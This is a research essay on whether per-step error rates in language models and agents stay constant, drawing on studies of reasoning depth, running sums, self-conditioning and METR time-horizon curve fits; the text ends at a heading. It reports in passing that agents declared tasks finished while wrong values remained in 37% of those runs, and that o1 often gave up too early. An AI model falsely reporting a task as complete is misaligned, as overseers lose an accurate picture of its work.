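If p is constant, accuracy can never rise with depth. Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, found several cases where it did. They defined logical operators by a table of inputs and outputs, gave some of them invented names, and asked five models to evaluate chains of up to ten operations. One operator, TARN, is true only when both its inputs are false. GPT-4o scored 36% on TARN chains of depth 2 and 98% at depth 3. It did better at depth 3 because it wrote more, working through the problem in an average of 321 tokens instead of answering in 5. When Rao and colleagues told it to look up each step in the table, its accuracy at depth 2 rose by 62 percentage points.

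Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy dipped at depth 7. On an operator called ZENT, which is "exclusive or" under another name, it scored 96% at depth 6, 80% at depth 7 and 100% at depth 8. Across all the operators, it made 31 errors at depth 7. In every one, the written steps were correct, but the model then stated the opposite of the value it had computed. A repeat of the experiment produced 34 such errors in 300 problems, and in each the model answered false after its working had arrived at true. Instructing the model to look up each step eliminated these errors. Because they occurred after the last inference, a per-inference error rate doesn't account for them.

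The same inference can also be easier or harder depending on what the model has to do with it. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) built 15 tasks around short formal proofs. In proof checking, a model has to find any faulty step in a finished proof. In proof masking, it has to recover missing parts of a proof from the parts that remain. Both tasks could use the same ten-line proof and so have the same depth, but checking is close to a series of separate judgments about each line, as p^d assumes, whereas in masking the later lines give clues about the earlier ones. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also report that models often write proofs with local errors that they reject when they see the same inference on its own, so accuracy on isolated inferences would overestimate per-step accuracy in whole proofs.

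### Does depth measure the amount of work?

The best reply on behalf of a constant rate is that depth counts the wrong thing, because a model first has to find the shortest chain. If the work needed at depth d is W(d) operations, and each goes right with probability p, then

success = p^W(d).

Suppose each operation succeeds with probability p = 0.999 and the number of operations, W, doubles with every level of depth d, so that W = 2^d. Accuracy is then 97% at depth 5, 77% at depth 8, 36% at depth 10 and 2% at depth 12. A plot of accuracy against depth shows a plateau followed by a collapse, even though every operation is equally likely to fail.

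Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, varied search and depth separately. Each model received a graph, written as a list of one-way links between numbered points, and had to give a path from a start to a goal. The number of branches is how many links leave the start, and the lookahead is how many rounds of search it takes to tell which branch is right. They tested lookaheads from 2 to 800, with ten graphs for each combination of branches and lookahead. Every model's accuracy dropped abruptly toward zero as the lookahead grew, and it dropped at smaller lookaheads when there were more branches. The drop came earlier still when they rewrote the links as everyday rules (if someone is a cat, then they are a mammal) and asked only for the next step of the proof. On that version, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 began to collapse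 between lookaheads of 10 and 64.

The effect of branches supports the reply, because more branches mean more searching at the same depth, but the abruptness of the drop does not. A program can solve these puzzles in time proportional to their size, so for a given number of branches the work should grow roughly in proportion to the lookahead. A constant risk of error per link would then produce an ordinary exponential decline in accuracy, which would be steeper with more branches. Rameshkumar and colleagues also tested graphs with no branches, which only require following a single chain of up to 1,536 links. The models' accuracy held up over much longer chains on these graphs, but it still dropped.

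Another of their results points to an explanation. When the prompt listed the links of a chain in the order of travel, every model was nearly perfect. What seems to be hard is finding the next link in a shuffled list. They read 20 of R1's reasoning traces that wrongly ended in "no path", and in 15 of them R1 had overlooked a link that was on the list and that it needed. In a shuffled chain of d links, each of the d steps requires finding one entry among d. If the risk of missing it is proportional to the length of the list, the hazard per step is c × d for some small constant c, and

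success = exp(−c × d²).

With c set so that success is 50% at 100 links, this gives 99% at 10 links, 84% at 50 and 6% at 200. A constant hazard across all puzzle lengths would give 93%, 71% and 25%. Here the risk is the same at every step of a given puzzle but higher in longer puzzles. The early errors in the long mazes resemble this pattern, but the length of the text can't be their cause because the mazes were all the same size.

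The Prolog results allow a test of the reply because Al-Negheimish and colleagues included only the rules and facts needed for each proof, so a program's length is a fair measure of the work. Most rules have more than one condition, and the median program length nearly doubles every two levels between depths 4 and 10. The table compares the average accuracy of the four open-weight models with two constant-rate curves, both corrected for guessing and set to match the data at depths 0 and 10.

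| Depth | Median length (tokens) | Observed accuracy | Constant rate per level | Constant rate per token of program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| 2 | 197 | 99.1% | 90.9% | 98.0% |
| 4 | 351 | 97.8% | 84.1% | 95.3% |
| 6 | 690 | 89.5% | 78.4% | 89.8% |
| 8 | 1,329 | 84.3% | 73.7% | 81.3% |
| 10 | 2,543 | 69.8% | 69.8% | 69.8% |

Predicting accuracy from a constant rate per level gives errors of up to 14 percentage points, compared with at most about 3 for a constant rate per token. This evidence suggests that the plateau appears largely because accuracy is plotted against depth, while the size of the problem grows much faster than depth.

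Programs that require more steps also contain more text, and the two could affect accuracy differently. In the original data, depth and length are almost perfectly correlated (0.97), so a regression can't separate their effects reliably. Al-Negheimish and colleagues therefore wrote 50 programs of depth 10 and asked about conclusions at different depths within each one, which kept the text at about 2,600 tokens. The same four models scored 86% at depth 0, where the answer depends on a single fact, compared with 99% when they had only the short program to read. Within the long programs, accuracy then fell to 83%, 77%, 77%, 75% and 68% at depths 2 to 10. The researchers conclude that length and depth affect accuracy by comparable amounts.

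With the text held fixed, the plateau disappears and this second decline is close to exponential, as far as six results can show. A constant error rate of 5.9% per level, starting from 86.5% at depth 0, comes within 2.3 points of all six results, each of which has a sampling error of about 2 points. The amount of necessary work still varied, since a conclusion at depth 4 uses only a small part of a depth-10 program. If each rule carried the same risk of error, accuracy should have stayed at about 83% up to depth 4, but it was 77% at that depth. The data therefore fit a constant error rate per level in a text of fixed length better than a constant rate per operation. One possible explanation is that the models follow one branch of a proof and assume the others hold.

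This would also help to explain why the exponential did fairly well in the maze experiment. A maze of 40 by 40 rooms takes about 1,600 connections to describe, whether the route has 10 actions or 100. In the grid and variable tasks, the updates come in the order the model has to apply them, so it doesn't have to search for them. The text still affects the error rate per action. When Ramezanali and colleagues added as many false or irrelevant facts to the mazes as there were true ones, Gemini's success on routes of 40 to 60 actions fell from over 70% to about 20%. For a 50-action route, this implies that the error rate rose from 0.7% to 3.2% per action.

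Unprovable queries have no obvious depth, because there is no chain to measure. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, point out that the difficulty of such a query is the effort of showing that no proof exists, which depends on the search method. They define it as the number of rounds of applying every available rule until nothing new follows. A model has to complete all those rounds to be sure that no proof exists, but it can stop as soon as it finds one. Vompa and Tammet also found that random puzzles can contain cues to the answer. In one standard set, the number of times the query appears in the problem correlated at 0.43 with whether it was provable. A model could use such cues to score well above 50% on deductions it can't do, which would make its deductive ability seem to decline more slowly with depth than it does.

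Accuracy could also drop suddenly when deductions become longer than those a model trained on. Vompa and Tammet trained small models on deductions of up to six levels and tested them on up to twelve. At the depths used in training, a model with enough layers did nearly as well answering directly as one that wrote out its steps, but at greater depths it needed the written steps. Rameshkumar and colleagues favor a similar explanation for large models. In a collection of real mathematical proofs, half had no more than 16 lines and three quarters no more than 32, which is about where the reasoning models began to fail at planning proofs. They can't confirm this explanation because the companies don't publish their training data.

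Another difficulty with the reply is that a constant risk per operation can explain a collapse only if the model keeps attempting the operations. In the path-finding experiments, R1 and o3-mini wrote less as the lookahead grew, although they rarely reached their output limits. In the Prolog study, the programs were 24 times longer at depth 22 than at depth 10, but only the Qwen3.5 models kept writing more as depth increased, while the length of the others' reasoning leveled off. These models seem to leave much of the work undone on the hardest problems, so their low scores there don't measure how often they would get an operation wrong if they tried it.

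## Does the risk of error stay the same within a single run?

Accuracy at different depths can't show whether the risk of error changes during a run. For the shuffled chains in the previous section, a hazard of c × d at every step gave a success rate of exp(−c × d²). Suppose instead that the hazard at step k is 2c × k, whatever the chain's length. Over d steps these hazards add up to about c × d², so at every depth the success rate is almost the same as before. In the first case the risk is constant within a run and depends only on the problem's length, but in the second it rises with each step. Distinguishing the two cases requires checking every step for errors.

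### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If the first two words are worth 46 and −64, the correct totals are 46 and −18.

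They ran open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, 100 times each. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 1% error rate would have made no mistakes in 86% of runs by then. Qwen3-32B's error rate over those turns must have averaged at least 4.5%.

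The first turn is easier than the others because the total starts at zero, so there is nothing to add. This may make the rise in risk look faster than it is. When Sinha and colleagues tested the parts of the task separately, models made almost no errors in looking up numbers or in adding two numbers, even over many turns. When the models received the numbers directly and only had to maintain the total, their accuracy fell slowly, and by less than on the full task. The difficulty seems to be keeping a total up to date while also looking things up.

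The researchers measured reliability after the first turn using *turn accuracy*, the share of runs in which the model correctly updates its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on. One possible reason is that the context gets longer, and another is that it contains more of the model's own mistakes.

### Long contexts and earlier mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tried to separate the effect of context length from the effect of the model's own earlier errors. They replaced the model's earlier answers with an artificial history in which they controlled the share of wrong answers, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, accuracy was still lower than at turn 1, which points to the length of the context. Larger models lost less accuracy, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and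 Qwen3-235B) lost almost none.

Accuracy at turn 100 was lower still when the history contained errors, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. This is *self-conditioning*, a model's tendency to make more errors when its context already contains its own errors. The three largest models showed the effect too. Sinha and colleagues suggest this happens because models are trained to produce likely continuations, and another mistake is a likely continuation of a history full of them.

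Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before they answer, often called thinking models, did not show this effect. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were correct. The researchers suggest that the training may reward success over plausible continuation. They also found that the models' reasoning about a new turn didn't refer back to earlier answers, which may be another reason. Gemma3 models, which lack this training, continued to self-condition even when asked to think step by step.

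Self-conditioning can't explain why a run fails when a single mistake is enough to fail it, because self-conditioning begins only after a mistake. The test with an error-free history is therefore the relevant evidence for the per-step accuracy p. In that test, p fell between turn 1 and turn 100 in the smaller models and hardly changed in the largest. Turn accuracy falls faster than p because it includes runs that already contain mistakes. Self-conditioning affects a task's outcome when the task tolerates some errors or the model can repair them.

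The same caution applies to agent failures. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis sessions, the share of failures caused by problems specific to long tasks ranged from 52% for GPT-5.4 to 69% for Kimi-K2.6. The most common of these were turns in which the model worked correctly but started from a wrong result from an earlier turn. Counting these turns as new errors would overstate the risk of error late in a session.

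Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in published records of failed agent runs. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require web search and other tools), 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text game) and 33% on WebShop (online shopping) resembled it, because the agents repeated earlier mistakes. They relied on other people's annotations of the failures and had no matching set of runs whose early steps were correct, so these figures can't show that early mistakes raised the risk of later ones.

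Thinking also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues gave the models many words at once and looked for the largest number of words they could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Models that answered directly, including DeepSeek-V3, could not handle more than six. If the error rate were constant, GPT-5's result would imply one error in about 9,750 steps, and Claude's one in about 1,940. But a single length per model, based on 20 to 50 runs, cannot show whether the rate was constant.

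Another of their experiments suggests that the error rate per word was not constant, at least for smaller models. They fixed the total number of words and varied how many the model received per turn. If the error rate per word were constant, the number of words per turn should make no difference. But Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns, while Gemma3-12B did best with very short or very long turns and badly with those in between.

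### Which part of a step becomes riskier

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored the parts of each step separately. In each of 20 runs, Qwen3-8B with thinking off received 400 ledger records, one per message. For each record, it had to state how many records it had processed so far, copy the record's code in capitals and add two integers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to flag the record as a duplicate instead.

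The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps. The error rate for copying codes and adding stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step, although a doubling between the first 200 steps and the last 200 is still consistent with the data. Only the recognition of duplicates clearly got worse. Its hazard rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. A second machine gave nearly the same results for duplicates and for the counter.

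Some of this increase comes from harder questions, because codes that the ledger repeats after 150 or 300 steps can appear only late in the run. For codes repeated after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 afterwards, so it got no worse at the same task. The rest of the increase comes from false alarms. The model wrongly flagged 1 of 3,860 new codes as duplicates before step 200 and 39 of 3,740 afterwards, when it had far more old codes to confuse them with. The hazard rises within the run because the model in effect searches a list that grows as it works.

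Earlier errors were in the context, so self-conditioning could have contributed to the rise. Serval therefore repeated the count using only steps with no earlier error of any kind. The error rate still rose, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385, but five errors are too few to measure the increase well.

The counter had a perfect record, but it failed in all 20 runs when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each message. The error rate for copying and adding showed no clear change. A single error rate per step would hide this difference between parts of the same step.

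Qwen3-32B showed the opposite pattern. Five of its 20 runs had a first error within 25 steps, and six had none in 400. If the risk of error per step were constant and low enough for six runs to finish without one, only one or two failures would be expected in the first 25 steps. Either the risk fell as the run went on, or some runs had a higher error rate from the start. The evidence is weak with only 20 runs, and the result remains significant under only the more lenient of Serval's two corrections for multiple comparisons.

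### Losing one's place

In *Staying on Task* (2026), Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg gave models documents with hundreds or thousands of short records and asked for the same operation on each, such as adding the numbers on a line or sorting a few identifiers. They turned off the models' thinking and graded the answer for every record. The most accurate model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, got 91% of records right when input and output totalled about 4,000 tokens, and 55% at 128,000.

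If every record had the same risk of error and each error affected only its own record, the share of correct records would not depend on document length. Results on arithmetic came close to this, with DeepSeek still scoring 96% in the longest documents, but it scored 26% on rearranging tables.

Part of the decline comes from models losing their place. They often sorted a list correctly, but it was the wrong list. In the longest documents, removing the line numbers reduced accuracy by about two thirds on sorting identifiers and on looking up variables. Without line numbers, the scoring program matches output lines to input lines by position, so one omitted line can make all the later ones count as wrong. Accuracy can therefore decline along such a document even if the risk of error at each line is constant. If a model has a chance e of skipping each line and makes no other errors, accuracy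 at line k is (1 − e)^k.

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested stronger models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, on operations repeated N times. One task was to replace each letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet. The others were adding long numbers and multiplying strings of Pauli operators, symbols from quantum mechanics with a small multiplication table. An answer counted only if all of it was right. Accuracy stayed near 100% for short strings and then dropped steeply, with the 50% point at lengths from 7 to 344 depending on the model and task. They fitted

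success = exp(−β₀ × N × α^(N−1)),

which is a constant hazard of β₀ when α = 1. The data ruled out a constant hazard on all 19 combinations of model and task. Three other curves that steepen with length fit about as well, so the steepening is well established but its exact form is not.

The researchers infer that errors at earlier steps raise the error rate at later ones. Their data don't show this, because they marked only whole answers, and errors after the first can't change the share of perfect ones. What must rise with length is the error rate in answers that are still correct. It could climb as the model writes, or it could be higher from the first letter of a long string. (Each prompt contained ten problems, so longer strings also meant much longer replies.)

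When the task was split, the length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on Pauli strings fell to 50% rose from about 80 to 136 with two pieces and 155 with three. If the error rate were constant, multiplying the pieces separately and joining the results would not help. Shorter pieces evidently have a lower error rate per symbol, though this too fits both explanations.

Even in plain copying, a model's accuracy can drop sharply as lists get longer. *SepSeq* (2026) reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct correctly reproduced every list of up to 256 numbers but only 14% of lists with 257 to 512 numbers. If the risk per number were constant, 14% success on the longer lists would imply at most 37% success on 256-number lists.

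### Do a few steps carry most of the risk?

All these experiments average over steps that may differ greatly in risk. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that a few key tokens carry nearly all of the risk. The best measurement behind this claim comes from Fang and colleagues, who found that models with lower prediction error on the 9% of tokens that depend on distant context scored higher on other tasks (a correlation of −0.96). Prediction error on the remaining 91% showed almost no relation to the scores. This is good evidence that some tokens matter more than others, but it doesn't measure how often models go wrong at each kind of token during a run.

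Even if the two error rates are real, the curve may keep the same shape. Suppose that 9% of tokens are key, that they are evenly spread and wrong 1% of the time, and that the rest are never wrong. Each thousand tokens then contain 90 key ones and carry the same 60% risk of an error, so success still declines exponentially with length. Arbuzov and colleagues only hypothesize that key tokens become rarer as a text grows, and a fixed share of 9% would contradict this. They also cite a method that compresses a context by 99% with a loss of less than 1.5% in accuracy. This suggests that a model needs few tokens to use a text, but it doesn't establish that the model makes few risky decisions when writing one.

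There is better evidence that errors concentrate in certain kinds of step. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) split the written reasoning of four small open models on seven tasks into single inferences, or hops, and located the first error in each failed answer. Each task had about five to ten possible types of error, and one or two of them caused most failures. In a word puzzle with 50 actions, where the answer depends on whether a count is odd or even, 78.6% of the errors came from recalling a wrong name.

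On the three tasks for which they plot Qwen2.5-7B's results, these main error types grew with the number of hops, while the others combined changed little. If each type had its own constant rate per hop, they would all have grown in the same proportion. The rate of recall errors therefore probably rose in longer problems. Recalling the right name from a longer list, recognizing a code among hundreds of old ones, and finding the next link in a shuffled chain all require the model to pick out one item from a collection that is larger in longer problems.

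These results come from small models. Li and colleagues also defined the main error types partly by how many errors they caused, which makes it less surprising that these types dominate but doesn't explain why they grew faster than the rest.

### What repair does to the error rate

Suppose a model makes an error at each step with probability 1 − p, and catches and corrects a share c of its errors before anything depends on them. Its effective error rate is (1 − p)(1 − c), and over d steps

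success = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)]^d.

If a model is 99% accurate per step and catches 80% of its errors, its effective error rate is 0.2% per step. The length at which its success rate falls to one half rises from 69 steps to 346, but success still declines exponentially with length. Final results alone couldn't distinguish this model from one that makes a fifth as many errors and catches none.

The curve changes shape if c, the share of errors the model catches, changes during the run. If a model catches 90% of its errors early on and 50% later, its effective error rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5% while p stays at 99%. Something like this happened when Sinha and colleagues told models to check their previous total before each update. Gemma3 models became more accurate at first, but the checks used up their context window and accuracy then collapsed sooner. Qwen3 models with thinking on barely improved,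 partly because they made arithmetic errors in the checks.

When errors can be repaired, self-conditioning can also affect the outcome. A corrected error can remain in the context and make another error more likely, so p can fall with each repair even if c stays the same.

Catching an error usually requires some information that the error hasn't corrupted. Serval changed the counter in one of the model's own lines to ten more than the true value. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it, a c of zero. When each later message began with the true count, the model was right again within two steps in every run. A single reminder was less reliable. In 15 runs of a related test, Serval gave one reminder after the counter's first error. The counter then stayed right for at least five steps in eight runs, but later went wrong again in four of those eight.

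An error can also remain uncorrected after it has been located. Li and colleagues found that they could often restore the right token by switching off one of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Even with a detector that used the correct answers to locate every error, this method raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy only from 41.7% to 61.3%. The share c is therefore the share of errors detected multiplied by the share of those that are fixed.

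In the running-sum task, hiding all but the most recent turns reduced self-conditioning and improved accuracy, because the mistakes existed only in the text. An agent's mistakes may also have changed files or databases. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They stopped each agent partway through filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan, after it had saved a wrong entry. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over, and the researchers measured how many of the next two or three unfinished or wrong entries ended up right.

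A note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value raised this share to 66%, compared with 51% for an equally long note with no useful content. Rewriting the history so that the agent seemed to have saved the correct value lowered it to 44%, compared with 50% for the original history. The correct value was visible in both cases, but the rewritten history gave the new model no reason to fix the grid.

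Agents also leave such errors behind on their own. Pakhomov and colleagues drew their cases from 1,350 runs, and the agent declared the task finished in 1,074 of them. In 393 of those 1,074 runs (37%), the grid still held a wrong value that the agent's tool had confirmed as saved. The confirmation was accurate, because the tool had saved what the agent asked for, but it didn't indicate that the value was wrong.

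## Does a constant failure rate per human minute fit the agent success curves?

METR records only whether each run succeeded, not when it went wrong. Evidence for a constant failure rate per human minute therefore has to come from the shape of the curve relating success rate to the time a task takes a human.

### Ord's case for a constant rate

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord considers what a time horizon means and why an agent that can do an 8-hour task can't necessarily do a 16-hour task by doing 8 hours of work twice. He argues that a long task is a chain of subtasks, all of which must succeed. An agent with a 50% chance of completing each 8-hour half has only a 25% chance of completing the whole 16-hour task.

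Ord's main evidence was a chart of six agents' success rates on tasks of different lengths, with METR's log-logistic curves, to which he added an exponential curve for each agent. The exponential fitted better than the log-logistic for some agents and worse for others, and he judged it about as good overall. He considered the exponential much more plausible before seeing the data because it has one parameter to fit instead of two. He didn't calculate how well either curve fitted, and he called for a formal comparison.

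Ord also compared the 50% and 80% horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. A constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and he considered the difference within the margin of error. But this model was a favorable case, because across all their models, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant hazard predicts a factor of 3.1.

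Simplicity doesn't favor the exponential as much as Ord suggests, because a rival account can also manage with one number per agent. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task like an opponent in a rating system such as the one used for chess. In the Bradley–Terry model, a player's chance of winning is their own score divided by the sum of both players' scores. If the agent's score is T50 and the task's score is its human time t, then

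success = T50 / (T50 + t).

This model is METR's log-logistic curve with β fixed at 1, so T80 is exactly a quarter of T50. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's T80/T50 ratio of 0.25 fits this prediction better than it fits Ord's. The model treats a long task as a stronger opponent, with no steps over which errors could compound.

METR's tasks also differ from a chain in which any mistake is fatal. Kwa and colleagues list as a limitation that very few of the tasks punish single mistakes. The hazard must therefore be the rate at which the agent gives up or makes mistakes it never repairs. They classified 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and found that it had abandoned the task too early in 16. A constant risk of giving up would produce an exponential curve just as a constant risk of error would, so even a perfect fit wouldn't show that agents fail because they get subtasks wrong.

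(Kwa and colleagues themselves describe the fall in success as well fitted by an "exponential model", but they mean something different. They fitted a straight line to the average success rate of all models against the logarithm of human time. On that line, each doubling of length costs the same number of percentage points, whereas under a constant hazard it squares the success rate.)

### The Weibull refit and Ord's change of view

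Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull and log-logistic curves to METR's results for each model. A constant hazard means κ = 1, so a confidence interval for κ tests it directly. Hamilton obtained the intervals by bootstrapping, or refitting the curve many times to random resamples of the data. He also estimated all the models together in a hierarchical Bayesian analysis.

κ was below 1 for every model. It was roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for the strongest models, and 0.37 for METR's human contractors. It showed no clear trend as models improved. Newer models failed less often, but their curves kept about the same shape. Hamilton warns that the estimates rest on limited data, especially for early models that failed nearly everything, and he doesn't think the result for GPT-2 can be interpreted.

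The Weibull and the log-logistic each fit better for seven models. Hamilton compared them using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters. Both curves have two parameters, so the comparison depends only on fit. The hierarchical analysis slightly favored the log-logistic.

In February 2026, Ord wrote that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been enough, since the Weibull includes the exponential as a special case and can't fit worse. He concluded that agents do better than his constant-hazard model predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. He slightly prefers the Weibull to the log-logistic because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he accepts that the data don't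 settle the choice.

The models all attempted the same tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Kwa and colleagues report that models tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between models. A few unusually hard short tasks or unusually easy long ones in the suite would lower κ for many models at once.

The fit also depends on the task suite. Zhao refitted the log-logistic curve to METR's original suite and found a β above 1 for 15 of 32 models, including o3 (1.07) and GPT-5 (1.11). Those two values give T80/T50 ratios of 0.27 and 0.29, not far below the 0.32 that a constant hazard predicts, although Zhao gives no confidence intervals for β. On the larger Time Horizon 1.1 suite, only one of 20 models had a β above 1. Experts estimated the human times for most of the long tasks in that suite, and errors in human time tend to flatten the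 curve, so they may explain part of the difference.

All these results describe the curve averaged over many tasks, not the hazard within any one of them.

### The ratio test on Claude Opus 4.5

The prediction failed badly for Claude Opus 4.5. METR measured a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on its original suite, which under a constant hazard implies an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. The measured 80% horizon was 27 minutes. A Weibull curve would need a κ of about 0.48 to reproduce the measured ratio of 0.09 between the 80% and 50% horizons.

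After seeing Hamilton's preliminary results, Ord was fairly sure that Opus 4.5 would have a low κ, close to the human value. But when Hamilton added the model, its κ was similar to that of other agents. Ord writes that he is puzzled and suspects the data for any single model are too noisy.

The two results may differ partly because they come from different data. Hamilton added Opus 4.5 after METR released new results, whereas the 27-minute figure comes from the original suite.

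METR's fitting mistake also affected the published figures. In a note for METR (2026), the statistician Alexander Barry explains that the penalty term made every curve too shallow. This generally lowered 80% horizons and raised the 50% horizons of strong models, so the published ratio of 80% to 50% horizons was lower than the data warranted.

The 50% horizon was also very uncertain. At its lower confidence limit of 1 hour 49 minutes, a constant failure rate would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, not far from the 27 minutes that METR measured. The upper limit was 4.4 times the estimate, according to METR (2026), and the larger suite reduced that ratio only to 2.3.

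### How a few tasks shape the curve

Fits to individual agents are uncertain because METR has few tasks at the lengths that matter most. In the original data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours and never on tasks of two to four hours, but Kwa and colleagues report that it completed some tasks longer than four hours. A curve that falls steadily with task length cannot reproduce this pattern.

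| Task length | Constant hazard | Log-logistic | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 hours | 37% | 41% | about 60% |
| 2–4 hours | 14% | 26% | 0% |

The predictions in the table use METR's horizons for this model and the logarithmic midpoint of each range (85 and 170 minutes). The constant-hazard and log-logistic curves are both too low in the first range and too high in the second, and each is closer in one of the ranges.

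Only six tasks fell between two and four hours. If an agent either always or never completes a given task, one that can do 26% of tasks in this range would fail all six 16% of the time, and one that can do 14% would fail all six 40% of the time. The zero success rate is therefore weak evidence about which curve is right, although it pulls the fitted 50% horizon down to 59 minutes, below a range of task lengths in which the model succeeded more often than not.

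Running the agent more times on the same six tasks wouldn't help much. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

The curve also spans different collections of tasks, and Kwa and colleagues point out that success rates jump between the single actions and the longer HCAST tasks. Some of the fitted slope comes from this change in task type.

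The constant rate has a more serious problem with tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve shared by all agents. They found that tasks in this range are almost equally difficult for agents, although the longest take people 15 times as long as the shortest. Under a constant hazard, an agent that completes 60% of two-minute tasks should complete only 0.05% of thirty-minute tasks (0.6 to the power of 15). The Bradley–Terry curve predicts 9%, which is also far too steep a drop.

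This is stronger evidence against a constant rate than the results for any one agent, because it draws on all 26 agents in the analysis. But it doesn't show how the hazard behaves during a run. Human time may be a poor measure of difficulty for tasks of these lengths.

One of the original study's main authors wrote in a January note for METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the horizons. The shape of the curve is even less certain, since it is judged from the ratio of two horizons, which is affected by the errors in both.

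### What happened when METR changed the curve

Barry refitted the success rates with about a dozen methods, including the log-logistic, the Weibull, a curve with much thicker tails, and several methods that assume no formula, such as a rolling average. For Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest 50% horizon, estimates from the reasonable alternatives differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Estimates for other models generally varied less.

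To compare the methods, he left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each method to the rest, and predicted success on the missing family. A log-logistic curve with the same slope for every agent predicted best. The Weibull, the ordinary log-logistic and a local regression were slightly worse, and about equal to each other. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison between shared and separate slopes and found that the shared slope was better on 11 of 12 measures.

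Barry didn't test the exponential, so his results don't provide the comparison Ord asked for. They do support part of Ord's view, since one number per agent predicts at least as well as two. But the slope the agents share is shallower than a constant hazard rate allows. It gives every agent a T80/T50 ratio of about 0.19, while a constant hazard rate predicts 0.32.

Errors in human times might account for some of this gap. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between a third of a task's true length and three times that length. For expert estimates, the corresponding factor is four. Such errors place some hard tasks among the short ones and some easy tasks among the long ones, which makes success appear to fall more gradually. To estimate the effect, he added more errors of the same kind, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to a dataset with no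 errors. The table shows the horizons for Opus 4.6 before and after this correction. (The figures before correction follow from the percentage changes that he reports.)

| Curve | T50 | T80 | T80/T50 | T50, corrected | T80, corrected | T80/T50, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | 12.0 h | 1.2 h | 0.10 | 7.6 h | 1.3 h | 0.17 |
| Log-logistic, capped at 99.5% | 11.2 h | 1.3 h | 0.11 | 7.1 h | 1.4 h | 0.20 |
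| Log-logistic, shared slope | 8.4 h | 1.6 h | 0.19 | 7.9 h | 1.5 h | 0.19 |
| Weibull | 11.2 h | 1.1 h | 0.10 | 6.8 h | 1.2 h | 0.18 |

These fits don't include the old penalty term, so METR's mistake doesn't fully explain the low ratio. Correcting for errors in human times brings the four methods closer together, but the ratio remains well below 0.32. The correction is very uncertain. Barry can't rule out that the 50% horizons of the leading models should be 60% lower, or that 80% horizons should be 50% higher. If both were true of Opus 4.6, its ratio would be about 0.36, and a constant hazard would be consistent with the data.

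Stray failures on very easy tasks also flatten the fitted curve, because METR's method heavily penalizes a failure where the curve predicted near-certain success. One failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% carries the same penalty as ten failures on tasks at 50%.

When Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, which raised the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon from about 0.10 to at least 0.22. Under a constant hazard, an agent with a 12-hour 50% horizon should fail only 1.4% of 15-minute tasks, and even fewer shorter ones. Any failures beyond that must have a cause other than compounding, such as a broken task or a lapse unrelated to length. They would also lower κ in a Weibull fit, which may partly explain why Hamilton found κ below 1.

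### Why the human curve is flatter

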